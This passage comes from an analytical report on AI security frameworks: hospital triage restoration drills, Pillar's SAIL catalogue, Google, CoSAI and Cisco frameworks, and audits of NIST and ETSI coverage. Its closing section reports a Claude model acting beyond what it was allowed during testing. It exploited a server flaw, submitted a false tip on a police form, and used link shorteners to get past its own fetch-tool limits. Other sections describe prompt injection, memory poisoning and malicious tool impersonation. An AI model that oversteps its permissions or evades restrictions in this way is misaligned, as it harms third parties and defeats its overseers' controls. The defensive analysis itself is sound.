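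This is a plausible account of how the phases fit together, but it doesn't show that they work. The hospital is hypothetical, and the paper includes no measurements and no comparison with a team that lacked the framework. The conclusion refers to an evaluation across "real-world use cases in healthcare and finance", but the paper has no finance case.

The example is even weaker as evidence about security, because nobody attacks the model. The paper also describes SafeML, one of its security tools, inconsistently. In the section on training, SafeML protects data while several computers train a model together, but in the hospital example it is a filter that detects weakness to adversarial inputs and misuse through prompts.

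A hospital with old records could run a better test. It could train a model on notes written before 2020, feed it the 2020 notes in order, and count the weeks that passed and the diagnoses the model missed before monitoring raised an alarm. To test security, it could add poisoned notes to the retraining data and see which phase stopped them.

The framework also assumes access to the model's design, training data and evaluation process, which a hospital often lacks for a product it has bought. Arora and Hastings acknowledge this and suggest that users of such products might have to rely on contracts, documentation, certificates and monitoring of the product's behaviour. Many hospitals would usually have to rely on these.

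### Restoring a tool that ranks emergency patients

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and nurses can overrule it. The supplier guide rates AI-driven triage as High impact. The hospital wants to adapt the control "a known good state can be restored", which the UK code only recommends.

Patients keep arriving during the repair, so the hospital cannot start with the model or the supplier. It needs one time limit for switching to manual ranking and a much longer one for restoring the tool. The council lets each hospital set these limits, so the numbers below are examples for a department with 200 arrivals a day.

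| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker or a faulty update makes the tool rank urgent patients too low. |
| Known good state | The latest model version, with its settings and connections, that passed the hospital's tests and that the incident didn't affect |
| Hospital owner | The emergency department's clinical director, represented on each shift by the nurse in charge |
| Supplier owner | A named incident manager who answers the phone at any hour |
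| Trigger | A monitoring alert, a warning from the supplier, or the nurse in charge suspecting the rankings |
| Manual fallback | Within 5 minutes, the nurse in charge hides the ranking and staff rank new arrivals by hand. Within 30 minutes, nurses reassess everyone waiting. |
| Patient review | Within 2 hours, the hospital lists every patient the tool may have misranked. A doctor reviews them, starting with those who have gone home. |
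| Restoration | Within 24 hours, the supplier restores the known good state and the hospital tests it. |
| Return to use | The clinical director and the head of information security both approve. |

The supplier also has to warn the hospital quickly. The council's suggested limits for reporting incidents range from 2 to 72 hours, depending on the guide and the kind of incident. This department would see about 600 patients in 72 hours. The contract should require a phone call within an hour, in which time the tool would rank about eight more patients.

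The hospital needs part of the 24 hours for testing, even though that is a long time for a computer system to be down. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so restoring the model file alone may not be enough. The previous version may also be unavailable if the supplier rents its model from a company that has withdrawn that version. The contract should require the supplier to keep at least one approved version running, and the department should have enough staff to rank patients by hand for 48 hours in case the restoration fails.

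The two guides differ on when a hospital may start using the tool again. The supplier guide allows the hospital to go back to an earlier version after shortened tests and plan a lasting solution later. The governance guide requires the hospital to find and fix the root cause first. A reasonable compromise is to allow the earlier version back before the root cause is fixed if the evidence shows that the cause was confined to the new version. If nobody knows how the attacker got in, the department should keep ranking by hand, because the attacker could tamper with the restored version too.

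If the FDA regulates the tool as a device, the hospital also needs to decide whether it must report an injury under the FDA's rules. That decision shouldn't delay the fallback.

### The drill

The Health Sector Coordinating Council requires hospitals to test a manual fallback at least once a year, and more often for high-risk systems. This hospital could run an unannounced two-part drill twice a year, once at night.

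In the first part, the nurse in charge hides the ranking for an hour during a real shift. An observer can still see it and steps in if a patient seems in danger. Staff pass if they meet the 5-minute and 30-minute limits and the observer never has to step in. The drill also shows whether relying on the tool has caused nurses to lose the skill of ranking patients, a risk the council calls skill atrophy.

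The hospital should check the connected systems at the same time. The council gives the example of a triage agent whose failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. If those agents still use the hidden ranking, the right patient might be first in the queue but have no bed ready.

The second part takes place on a copy of the tool. The supplier loads a version altered to rank some urgent patients too low and changes one security setting. Starting with a call to the incident manager's number, the hospital and supplier have 24 hours to restore the approved version. They pass if:

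- the model file's hash matches the approved one;
- every security setting matches the approved list;
- a random sample of 300 past urgent patients get the same urgency level as when the hospital approved the tool.

Checking the hash confirms that the restored file matches the approved version, and testing with patient records also checks the system's settings and connections. If the restored system gave a different level to 1% of urgent patients, a sample of 300 urgent patients would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). Neither check would reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved version.

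### When clinicians and security staff disagree

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the hospital's network can change the rankings, and the supplier needs three weeks to fix the flaw. The chief medical officer wants to keep using the tool because urgent patients now see a doctor sooner, but the head of information security wants to switch it off.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives hospital committees four rules for such conflicts:

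1. Patient safety comes first.
2. An unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients rules the tool out, whatever its clinical benefit.
3. The committee can accept other risks in writing, with compensating controls and a deadline for the fix.
4. The head of information security, the medical or clinical informatics chief and the privacy officer can each take an unresolved disagreement to the executives.

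The second rule seems to settle the case in the security team's favor, provided the danger to patients counts as "unmitigated". If the hospital isolates the tool from the rest of the network and a nurse checks every low ranking, the committee could decide that the danger is under control and apply the third rule instead.

The council also recommends weighing benefits against risks, including how much clinicians need the tool. This makes the second rule less strict, which is sensible because removing a useful tool can also harm patients. The committee should ask both sides to estimate how many patients might come to harm in the next three weeks if the tool stays on, and how many if it is turned off.

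The council's template for a committee charter leaves out the second rule and the deadline in the third. Its numbering jumps from 2 to 4, which suggests an editing mistake. A hospital that copies the template should restore the missing rule and deadline, or its security team will have no written rule for blocking a dangerous tool.

The off switch can cause a similar conflict. The council wants several people to authorise high-impact uses of it, with strong login checks, which makes it harder for an attacker to shut down a clinical system. But a nurse who sees a patient with chest pain at the bottom of the list can't wait for a second person to approve. The hospital can solve this by letting one nurse hide the ranking from the screens, which changes nothing in the system itself, and requiring two people to disable the tool or cut off its access to patient records.

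## Frameworks led by technology companies

The frameworks for finance and healthcare came from coalitions in which suppliers were only some of the members. Other frameworks come from a single technology company, which decides their content and may sell products that implement its advice. Pillar Security, a startup that sells AI security software, published one of these, the Secure AI Lifecycle framework (SAIL), in July 2025 and released version 2.0 a year later.

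SAIL is a catalogue of risks sorted into seven phases. Each entry describes a risk, gives an example, lists the parts of the system it affects, suggests mitigations and cites related items in other frameworks. *Introducing the SAIL Framework* (Sarig and Karliner, 2025) presents it as an operational guide that complements broader documents such as the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

### The seven phases

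*Introducing SAIL 2.0 Framework* (Balzam and Yakir, 2026) keeps the seven phases and rewrites them for agents. The sample risks below are from version 1, mostly as reported in *Pillar Security’s Framework Adds to Industry’s Growing AI Security Momentum* (Smith, 2025).

| Phase | What the team does | What version 2 adds or stresses | Sample risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Sets an AI policy, considers likely threats, and vets new data and models | Vetting the tools that agents will use | Inadequate AI policy |
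| 2. Code/No Code | Lists every model, dataset and tool, whoever built it | Listing agents and their identities | AI that staff use without approval |
| 3. Build | Maps how these assets connect and ranks the risks | Mapping each agent's permissions, memory and links to other agents | Data poisoning |
| 4. Test | Attacks the system | Hijacking an agent's goal or poisoning its memory | Incomplete red teaming |
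| 5. Deploy | Filters inputs and outputs | Checking every action against policy, with a way to stop an agent midway | Direct prompt injection |
| 6. Operate | Isolates risky systems from the rest of the network | Isolating agents from each other | An agent running unsafe code that it wrote |
| 7. Monitor | Logs activity and looks for attacks or falling accuracy | Retiring agents | Undetected drift |

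The phase names are slightly misleading because in the Build phase, for example, the team analyses the system's security rather than building anything. A bank that already uses AI should probably start with phase 2, because it can't write a sensible policy for systems it doesn't know it has. None of the phases is mainly about updates, so the bank would also need its own rule that a new model goes back to phase 4.

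Retirement is only partly new in version 2, although Balzam and Yakir describe it as new. Pillar Security's *Build Your AI Security Roadmap With the SAIL Framework*, the version 1 page as it stood in January 2026, already mentioned decommissioning under phase 7. Version 2 gives much more detail. Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives the example of a pilot agent that a company has abandoned but whose identity and nightly task stay active for months. Anyone who took over that agent would have working access that nobody was watching.

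### From models to agents

Version 1 had more than 70 risks and version 2 has 91. One of the new entries, Pillar Security's *Agent Memory and Context Poisoning*, describes an attacker who plants instructions in a memory that several users' sessions share. If the bank's chatbot had such a memory, one customer could influence the next customer's loan verdict. Pillar's mitigations include giving each agent and each client organisation a separate memory. The bank would also need to give each customer a separate memory.

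Pillar Security also widened some old entries. Version 1 had a risk about badly designed system prompts, and its *Insecure Agent Instructions Prompt and Configuration Design* entry extends what seems to be the same risk to agent configuration files, where an attacker could hide instructions using invisible characters. Other entries barely changed, since version 1 already covered agents that write their own code or install software while running.

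Version 2 also sorts agents by location into three zones: code and build pipelines, managed cloud platforms, and staff computers. The bank's chatbot might be in the first two, while a coding assistant on an engineer's laptop would be in the third, where it can reach that engineer's passwords. Balzam and Yakir call the third zone the most under-governed but give no figures. The zones are still useful because different teams usually manage laptops and cloud services, and each may assume the other is watching the agents.

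The new focus makes SAIL less useful to companies with older kinds of AI, because much of version 2 is written for systems that call tools and remember conversations. A bank that scores loans with a conventional model could use SAIL's general advice on testing and monitoring, but it would need guidance from elsewhere on attacks such as a subtly altered payslip.

### One risk, from entry to control

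Risk 5.3 shows how the wording changed. The left column summarises Pillar Security's *Direct Prompt Injection*, and the right column summarises its *Direct Prompt Injection at Agent Entry*.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | User input or external data | User input |
| Example | A user tells the model to reveal confidential data. | A user tells the agent to send out the customer database with its export tool. |
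| Parts affected | Model endpoint and prompts | User's prompt, agent and tool |
| Mitigations | Input checks, output filtering, instruction defence, prompt hardening, adversarial testing | Input checks, defensive prompts, intent classification, adversarial testing, guardrails on high-risk chains of actions |

The new definition is better because version 2 treats indirect injection separately, as risk 6.5. But "SAIL 5.3" now has a narrower meaning than it did in 2025, although Balzam and Yakir describe the identifiers as stable. An audit report should therefore give the version along with the identifier.

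Suppose the bank's chatbot has an export tool that lets customers download their statements. The entry has no owner, pass mark or test, so the bank must turn it into a control. It could extend its login rule: "The export tool shall return only the records of the customer who is logged in." A tester would then bypass the model, send the tool 100 requests for other customers' records, and fail the system if any succeeded.

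The entry's list of mitigations doesn't clearly include that control. Most of the mitigations try to spot or resist a bad instruction, and a determined attacker can often get around them. The closest is "guardrails on high-risk action chains", which could mean many things. Pillar Security's *Build your AI Security roadmap with the SAIL 2.0 framework* (2026) gives better advice in its description of the Deploy phase, which calls for least-privilege access each time an agent uses a tool. An engineer who looked up only risk 5.3 might install several filters and still leave the tool able to export the whole database.

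The standards that the entry cites vary in how much they help:

| Cited item | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | The control supports this duty by limiting the damage from evasion, but covers only a small part of it. |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.9.4 | The link is loose, because this control is about using a system as intended. |
| OWASP LLM01 and ASI01 | OWASP recognises the same risk. These are lists of risks, so there is nothing to comply with. |
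| DASF 9.1 and 13.6 | Databricks, a data company, has related entries in its own AI security framework. |
| AIUC-1, B001 and B005 | The bank should read both items, because the Cloud Security Alliance found no specific control against prompt injection in AIUC-1. |

AgentShield's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* defines ASI01 as goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection but is broader. Balzam and Yakir also list the NIST AI RMF among SAIL's mappings. The version 1 entry cited two items from the NIST framework, but the version 2 entry cites none. The same is true of Pillar Security's *Dynamic / On-the-Fly Dependency Injection*, though its description is unchanged. A bank that organises its work around NIST's functions should keep the old references. Pillar warns that its mappings show alignment, not automatic compliance.

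### Who contributed to SAIL

Sarig and Karliner thank 28 named "reviewers and contributors" for version 1, and Balzam and Yakir thank 16 for version 2. Seven people are on both lists. Sorted by the employers given, they fall roughly into these groups.

| Sector | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, cloud and online services | 11 | 3 |
| Security firms, consultants and IT services | 6 | 5 |
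| Healthcare | 4 | 1 |
| Manufacturing and consumer goods | 3 | 2 |
| Telecoms | 2 | 0 |
| Banking | 0 | 1 |
| Independent or unclear | 2 | 4 |

Many of them were chief information security officers, who would know whether a control is practical in a large company. Neither list includes anyone from a regulator, a university or a consumer group.

These practitioners' roles are less clear. Both announcements say that practitioners "co-developed" the framework, but the acknowledgements thank them for input and feedback, and the framework's website thanks them only for "valuable feedback". Pillar doesn't credit any of them with writing a phase or an entry, and it hasn't published their comments. Some may have rewritten whole passages and others may have just read and approved a draft, so "reviewer" is the safest description for all of them.

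Smith goes further, describing AT&T, Microsoft, Google Cloud and other companies as participants, but the list names individuals, and the person listed for Microsoft had already left the company. A bank shouldn't tell its board that Microsoft helped write SAIL, or present the listing of one JPMorganChase executive director as the company's endorsement of version 2.

### Google's framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

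Google also wrote its framework itself but later gave away much of the content. The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in 2023 with six broad elements and steps for applying them. Google then added specific risks and controls, and a questionnaire described in *SAIF Risk Assessment*. A company that answers the questions about its AI gets a report listing its likely risks, the reason for each and suggested mitigations. Google's guidance now also covers agents, including the danger that a third-party tool's description might trick an agent into harmful actions.

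In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) argue that putting an industry framework into practice requires close collaboration and a forum for it. CoSAI's founding members included Cisco and two of Google's competitors, Amazon and Anthropic. In September 2025, Google donated the data from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to CoSAI, which now maintains it as the CoSAI Risk Map (*Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, CoSAI, 2025). OASIS Open, a standards consortium, hosts CoSAI.

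The donation matters mostly because of the licence. CoSAI's GitHub repository publishes the map under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, even commercially, as long as they keep the notices. If the bank disliked CoSAI's next edition, it could keep using and adapting the old one. Google still runs its own SAIF website, so the two versions could diverge, and a bank should specify which one it follows.

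### Cisco's framework

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors all worked for Cisco, is broader than the frameworks from Pillar and Google. It combines attacks on AI with 25 categories of harmful content, from malware to profanity, because attackers often use a technical trick to get a model to produce such content.

The first version sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One subtechnique is impersonating a trusted agent or service. In the example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with higher priority, so agents send their queries to the attacker. A tester could quickly turn this into an experiment, but the first version is less helpful to an engineer looking for a defence because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't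 comprehensively list controls for each objective.

Cisco also compares its framework with others on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, while MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one each. The comparison mostly shows that Cisco met its own design goals, and it has no row for controls, where Cisco's framework would have done worse.

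Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a second version of the framework about nine months later. The new version merges prompt injection with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety limits) because researchers often disagreed about how to tell them apart, and the overlap made Cisco's detectors less reliable. It also adds an objective for agents that go wrong without an attacker, for instance by exceeding their authority. Companies deploying agents need to manage this risk too, although it concerns safety rather than security.

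Cisco reused old identifiers for the new material. For example, AITech-2.1 changed from jailbreaks in the first version to excessive agency in the second. A bank that compared its 2025 and 2026 test results by code alone could wrongly conclude that it had fixed a jailbreak vulnerability, when it had only stopped testing for it.

| | SAIL 2.0 | Google SAIF | CoSAI Risk Map | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
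| Scope | Security of AI, mainly agents | Security of AI, including agents | Security of AI | Security, harmful content and agent failures |
| Licence | "Open source", but with no licence named | Google's terms | Apache License 2.0 | Cisco's terms |
| Who can change it | Pillar, which takes feedback by email | Google | CoSAI, through a public repository | Cisco, which invites feedback |
| Level of detail | 91 risks with short lists of mitigations | Broad principles, plus risks linked to controls | SAIF's material as structured data | Very detailed on attacks, thin on controls |

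### What vendors add, and what they stand to gain

Vendors can revise a framework quickly. Pillar took a year and Cisco about nine months, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 took around four years to write. By July 2026, Pillar had mapped SAIL to OWASP's list of agent risks, which was then seven months old. Speed is weak evidence of quality, but it matters when new kinds of agent appear every few months.

Technology companies also see systems in use. In late 2026, Pillar's researchers published findings about flaws that let attackers run code through an official debugging tool for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, and through a program that loads models. Cisco merged two categories after it tried to build detectors for them and ran into a practical problem that a committee might never notice. But a category that suits a detector might not suit a bank deciding which safeguards to build.

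SAIL's structure reflects Pillar's commercial interest. Four of the seven phases correspond to products that Pillar sells: discovery, posture management, red teaming and runtime guardrails. Pillar Security's *The New Insider* quotes SAIL on the importance of discovering agents and then turns to Pillar's discovery product. The version 1 website offered companies a SAIL analysis "powered by the Pillar Security platform". Version 2 comes with an add-on for AI assistants that can turn the catalogue into questions for choosing an AI security tool. A bank that used those questions unedited would be comparing Pillar with its competitors on criteria drawn from Pillar's catalogue.

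None of this proves that Pillar distorted the content. Pillar may have built its products around problems its customers described, then written the framework around the same problems. The catalogue also includes risks that no product can fix, such as an inadequate AI policy. Other vendors also use SAIL. Qwiet AI, for example, maps its code scanner to phases 2 and 3, although it says the framework "lacks implementation details".

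The emphasis within entries is a better place to look for bias. Most of the suggestions for risk 5.3 involve filtering, classifying or testing, all of which a vendor can sell. The entry omits the cheapest defence, which is to remove an export tool that the chatbot doesn't need. But this is only one of 91 entries, and many authors with nothing to sell also recommend filters. To find out whether there is a pattern, someone would have to count how often Pillar omits a free or conventional alternative across the whole catalogue.

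The best defence of vendor frameworks is that anyone can check them for gaps. Pillar publishes its entries without requiring registration and cites its sources. The bank could take the attacks in NIST's taxonomy, or in another list by different people, look for each one in SAIL and note what is missing. It would learn less about why something was missing, since Pillar doesn't publish its reviewers' comments.

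### Questions for a buyer

1. **What does the licence allow?** "Free" may mean only free to read. A bank that plans to rewrite the controls or share them with its suppliers should get written permission if the vendor names no licence.
2. **Who will maintain the text in two years?** Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, interviews an analyst about which AI security products will survive as separate markets and which will become features of larger ones. Pillar announced on 9 November 2026 that Vanta would acquire it. Fairfield (2026), in *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’*, reports that Vanta sells governance and compliance software to more than 20,000 customers. It might invest more in SAIL, or turn it into a feature of its own product. The bank should keep a dated copy either way.
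3. **Can the bank meet each control without buying anything?** If it can't, it should ask the vendor which ordinary safeguard would achieve the same result.
4. **What did the named contributors do?** The vendor should be able to say who wrote the text, who only commented, and whether it rejected any serious objections.
5. **What happens to old identifiers?** The bank will use them in contracts and audit reports, so it needs a list of the entries that changed meaning between versions.
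6. **What do the popularity figures measure?** Balzam and Yakir report more than 50,000 downloads of SAIL in one passage and downloads by more than 50,000 security teams in another. One team can download a document many times, and neither figure shows how many companies used it or whether it stopped an attack.

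## Testing whether a framework covers the real threats

A bank can check whether a framework covers the attacks the bank will face by reading the text line by line for weak wording, comparing it with a list of attacks that somebody else drew up, and working out how its provisions would have applied to past incidents. The framework's popularity and list of contributors don't show whether it covers those attacks. A line-by-line reading can miss an attack that the text never mentions, and comparing the text with a threat list helps catch such gaps.

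### A line-by-line audit

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited the NIST AI RMF, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

Five researchers read each document separately and recorded every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They dropped the passages they couldn't agree on and gave each remaining concern a root cause, a probability and a severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a sample that favoured the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept if at least three experts accepted it. The total was 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI.

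The team scored each concern's risk by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4), then built four metrics from the scores.

| Metric | Formula | NIST | ALTAI | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Sum of risk scores ÷ number of concerns | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Risk scores from one cause ÷ all risk scores (average over causes shown) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
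| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each cause, its share of concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score, then add up | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

The best-known result is that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The formula counts a concern as unaddressed if the auditors rated it high or extremely high, so the figure is the share of their criticisms that they considered serious, not the share of threats to AI that NIST ignored. A framework whose only flaw was serious would have a gap of 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would have a gap of 50%.

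The published figure for NIST, 69.23%, also doesn't match the paper's own ratings. Madhavan and colleagues rate 19 of the 78 NIST concerns extremely high and 30 high, which gives (19 + 30) ÷ 78 = 62.8%. The published figure needs 54 serious concerns, five more. The difference may arise because the paper has two rules for rating a concern. A "likely" event of "moderate" severity counts as high in the rule next to the formula but as medium in the risk matrix. Five such concerns would account for the difference, and four or five would do the same for each of the other two documents. The paper's discussion gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%, while the abstract of the July 2025 revision keeps 69.23%.

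Two of the other metrics say little about security. The root cause scores for any document add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. ALTAI's concerns had three causes and the others' had four, which gives 0.33 and 0.25 whatever the concerns were. The Attack Vector Potential Index mostly measures how far the concerns bunch under one cause. ALTAI had 19, 5 and 4 concerns under its three causes, and if all of them carried about the same risk, the index would be:

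(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51

That is the published value, and the same shortcut reproduces the other two. The value doesn't show that following ALTAI exposes a company to more attacks, since a document with one trivial concern would score 1, the maximum.

A more basic objection to the audit is that NIST deliberately left technical controls to other documents. Madhavan and colleagues also criticise NIST for not defining "acceptable limits", but NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. They accept that the three documents may succeed at their original purposes, and their warning to organisations that use them as security guides is fair. But many of their concerns have little to do with attackers, such as their objection to the ICO toolkit's requirement that information be "easily accessible and easy to understand".

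The team acknowledges that the severity ratings are judgements. The five researchers agreed closely on whether a passage was a concern, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Those scores don't measure agreement on how likely or severe each concern was, and the metrics depend on both.

The method is worth copying even without the metrics. Two people at the bank could read its draft separately and record each weak phrase, what could go wrong, and a better wording. The repair can be small. For example, the auditors had said the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was unenforceable, and the experts replied that an organisation could make it enforceable by keeping a record of each consultation.

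### Comparison with a threat list

The second test starts with a list of attacks. An assessor checks the framework for provisions against each one and scores the coverage. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) uses a three-level scale. "Full" means that the framework has explicit operational controls or assigns responsibility for the problem, "partial" means that it gives general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" means that it has no relevant provision.

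Researchers scored five frameworks, including the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, against ten causes of governance failure in public bodies. None gave enough operational detail on "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without approval.

Their study also shows two ways such a comparison can go wrong. First, one of the ten causes is "speed asymmetry", which means that staff tend to adopt AI faster than institutions can change their rules. They say it produces no specific failure but makes all the other causes worse, so it's hard to imagine a control that would earn a "full" rating. Second, a rating may have no provision to support it. They rate the NIST framework as fully covering explainability through its "Explain function", but the framework has no function of that name. Requiring a provision number for every rating would have exposed the error.

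The table below applies the scale to ETSI's standard and cites a provision for each rating. It splits "partial" into two ratings. "Recommended" means the standard has a relevant measure, but only as a "should". "Open" means a "shall" applies but leaves all or most of the method to the reader. The table lists each provision under the stage where it would take effect, which isn't always where ETSI prints it. The "use" stage combines deployment and maintenance.

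| Attack or failure | Design | Development | Use | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Recommended: include it in threat modelling (5.1.3-1) | Full: document where public data came from (5.2.4-2) | Recommended: analyse logs for it (5.4.2-2) | Open: delete "applicable data" (5.5.1-2) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Open: withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Open: check and sanitise inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | Recommended: analyse logs for unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2) | Not applicable |
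| Model theft | Open: analyse threats (5.1.3-1) | Open: "proportionate protections" for confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Open: mitigate attacks through an API (5.2.2-2) | Open: delete "applicable data" (5.5.1-2) |
| Agent acting outside its task | Open: grant only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6) | Open: separate the development environment (5.2.2-3) | Recommended: analyse logs for unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2) | None |

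Of the 15 cells that apply, one is full, one is none and 13 are partial. If the bank gave half a point for each partial rating, ETSI would score 7.5 out of 15, or 50%. A framework that fully covered half the attacks and ignored the rest would score about the same, but the bank would have to do very different work to complete it. Splitting the partial ratings by the work they require is therefore more useful than the total. The bank can start by making the measure compulsory in the four "recommended" cells, but it has to write a control for each of the nine "open" cells.

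The last cell is "none" because the standard doesn't require anyone to cancel a retired agent's access to other systems. Another scorer could choose "open", because the instruction in provision 5.5.1-2 to delete "configuration details" might cover the agent's passwords. The model theft rating is also debatable, because that provision doesn't clearly mention the model file.

The result also depends on who picks the rows. Someone who knows the framework well will tend to think of attacks it covers, so the bank should take the list from a different publisher and settle it before anyone opens the framework. NIST's attack taxonomy is a reasonable choice.

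*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, names three subjects that security standards should also address for agents: task alignment, execution boundaries and communication between agents. ETSI's provisions never mention agents. Their rule on permissions sets part of an execution boundary, and it would cover another agent if an agent counts as one of the "other systems" in the rule. The provisions have very little on task alignment, meaning whether an agent keeps to the job it was given. The closest is a recommendation to check from the logs that models still produce "desired outputs".

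### What 480 incidents can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, ran the third kind of test on a large scale. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. Software searched the reports on each incident for words suggesting that the organisation had done what the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF or the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) expects after a system goes live. The possible ratings were compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant and lacking sufficient evidence.

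They found that 77.1% of incidents were non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. But the duties for high-risk systems hadn't begun to apply when these incidents happened, so "non-compliant" here can only mean that the public reports contain no sign of the monitoring the Act would require.

The study treats the same lack of evidence differently under the GDPR. Of the 219 incidents to which that law applied, 3.7% were compliant, 4.1% were non-compliant and 92.2% lacked sufficient evidence. If Mumtaz and colleagues had counted missing evidence as failure here too, the non-compliance rate would have been 96.3% instead of 4.1%. The true rate could be anywhere between those figures. The choice also affects their count of incidents that failed under two or more frameworks (47, or 9.8%), because only about nine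 incidents could count as GDPR failures.

A report's omission of a control is weak evidence that the control was missing, because the reports mostly contain what journalists notice. A company that withdraws a harmful system makes news, and the software found signs of a recall, suspension or shutdown in 57.5% of incidents. It found signs of a data protection impact assessment, an internal document that few reporters would ask about, in only 0.4%. Mumtaz and colleagues rightly argue that missing public documentation weakens accountability whether or not the control existed. But a bank can't tell whether a control would have helped without knowing whether it was in place.

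Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5% of the 24 incidents detected by an organisation's own monitoring were at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the 456 detected by outsiders. They warn that the first group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. They also used the detection method as one of the signs of compliance, so part of the gap follows from how they defined compliance. Monitoring may well help, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

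The study is less useful for security because Mumtaz and colleagues left out malicious misuse. To test a security framework, the bank would do better to replay perhaps 20 attacks and near misses, including its own. For its own cases, it can ask colleagues what controls were in place instead of guessing when the records don't mention them.

### Replaying one case

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on things Claude had done without authorisation during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

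- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal. This is a borderline case for AI security because nobody had attacked Claude, although the server's owner might see the first kind as an intrusion.

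The cases involving web forms are the easiest to replay. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case.

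Anthropic developed and ran the model, so it would be both developer and system operator under ETSI's definitions. The standard's exception for academic research doesn't fit a company testing a commercial model. The question is what the provisions would have required, whether or not Anthropic follows them.

| Provision | Strength | Would following it have prevented the false tip? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6: grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI needs, and assess their risk | Shall | Probably not. Anyone can submit a public form, so there was no permission to withhold. A careful risk assessment might have spotted the danger. |
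| 5.2.2-3: keep development and model tuning in separate environments | Shall | Only if testing counts as development and "separation" includes the live web. ETSI's stated reason concerns training data. |
| 5.1.4-1: build in the means for human oversight | Should | Only if a person had to approve each form. |
| 5.2.2-5: create and test an incident management plan | Shall | No, but it would help with the response. |
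| 5.4.2-1: log what users and the system do | Shall | No, but it would leave a record. |
| 5.4.2-2: analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour | Should | No, but it could reveal the first such form in time to stop the next. |

A company could therefore meet every "shall" in the table and still send the tip. The rule on permissions comes closest, but it covers access that somebody grants, and much of what an agent can do on the web needs no grant. The missing wording concerns actions. It might read:

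"Developers and System Operators shall list the kinds of action an AI system may take on systems they do not control, and shall enforce that list outside the model. During testing, the AI system shall not submit data to a live external system, run commands on it or bypass its access restrictions unless a named person has approved that action."

The bank would need this rule as soon as it tested an agent that fills in forms, because a practice loan application could reach a real credit reference agency. A person can't approve thousands of test submissions, so most tests would have to run on copies of websites. To check the rule, a tester could give the agent 50 copied pages with forms, ask it to invent tasks as Claude did, and confirm that nothing leaves the test environment. The filter has to block more than form submissions, because on some sites just opening a link can cancel a booking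 or confirm a payment.

Anthropic chose the simpler remedy of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports. That should prevent a repeat in those tests, but it makes them less realistic. Some of the actions happened during internal use, where an agent may need the web to do its job, so a list of permitted actions would still be useful there.

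Hindsight makes the framework look better in a replay than it is, because anyone who knows about the false tip can read a warning against it into "risk assessed". The bank could reduce this bias by giving two reviewers the framework and a description of the planned test, without the outcome, and asking which controls they would put in place. It should also try any new wording on other incidents, to avoid a rule that fits only this one.

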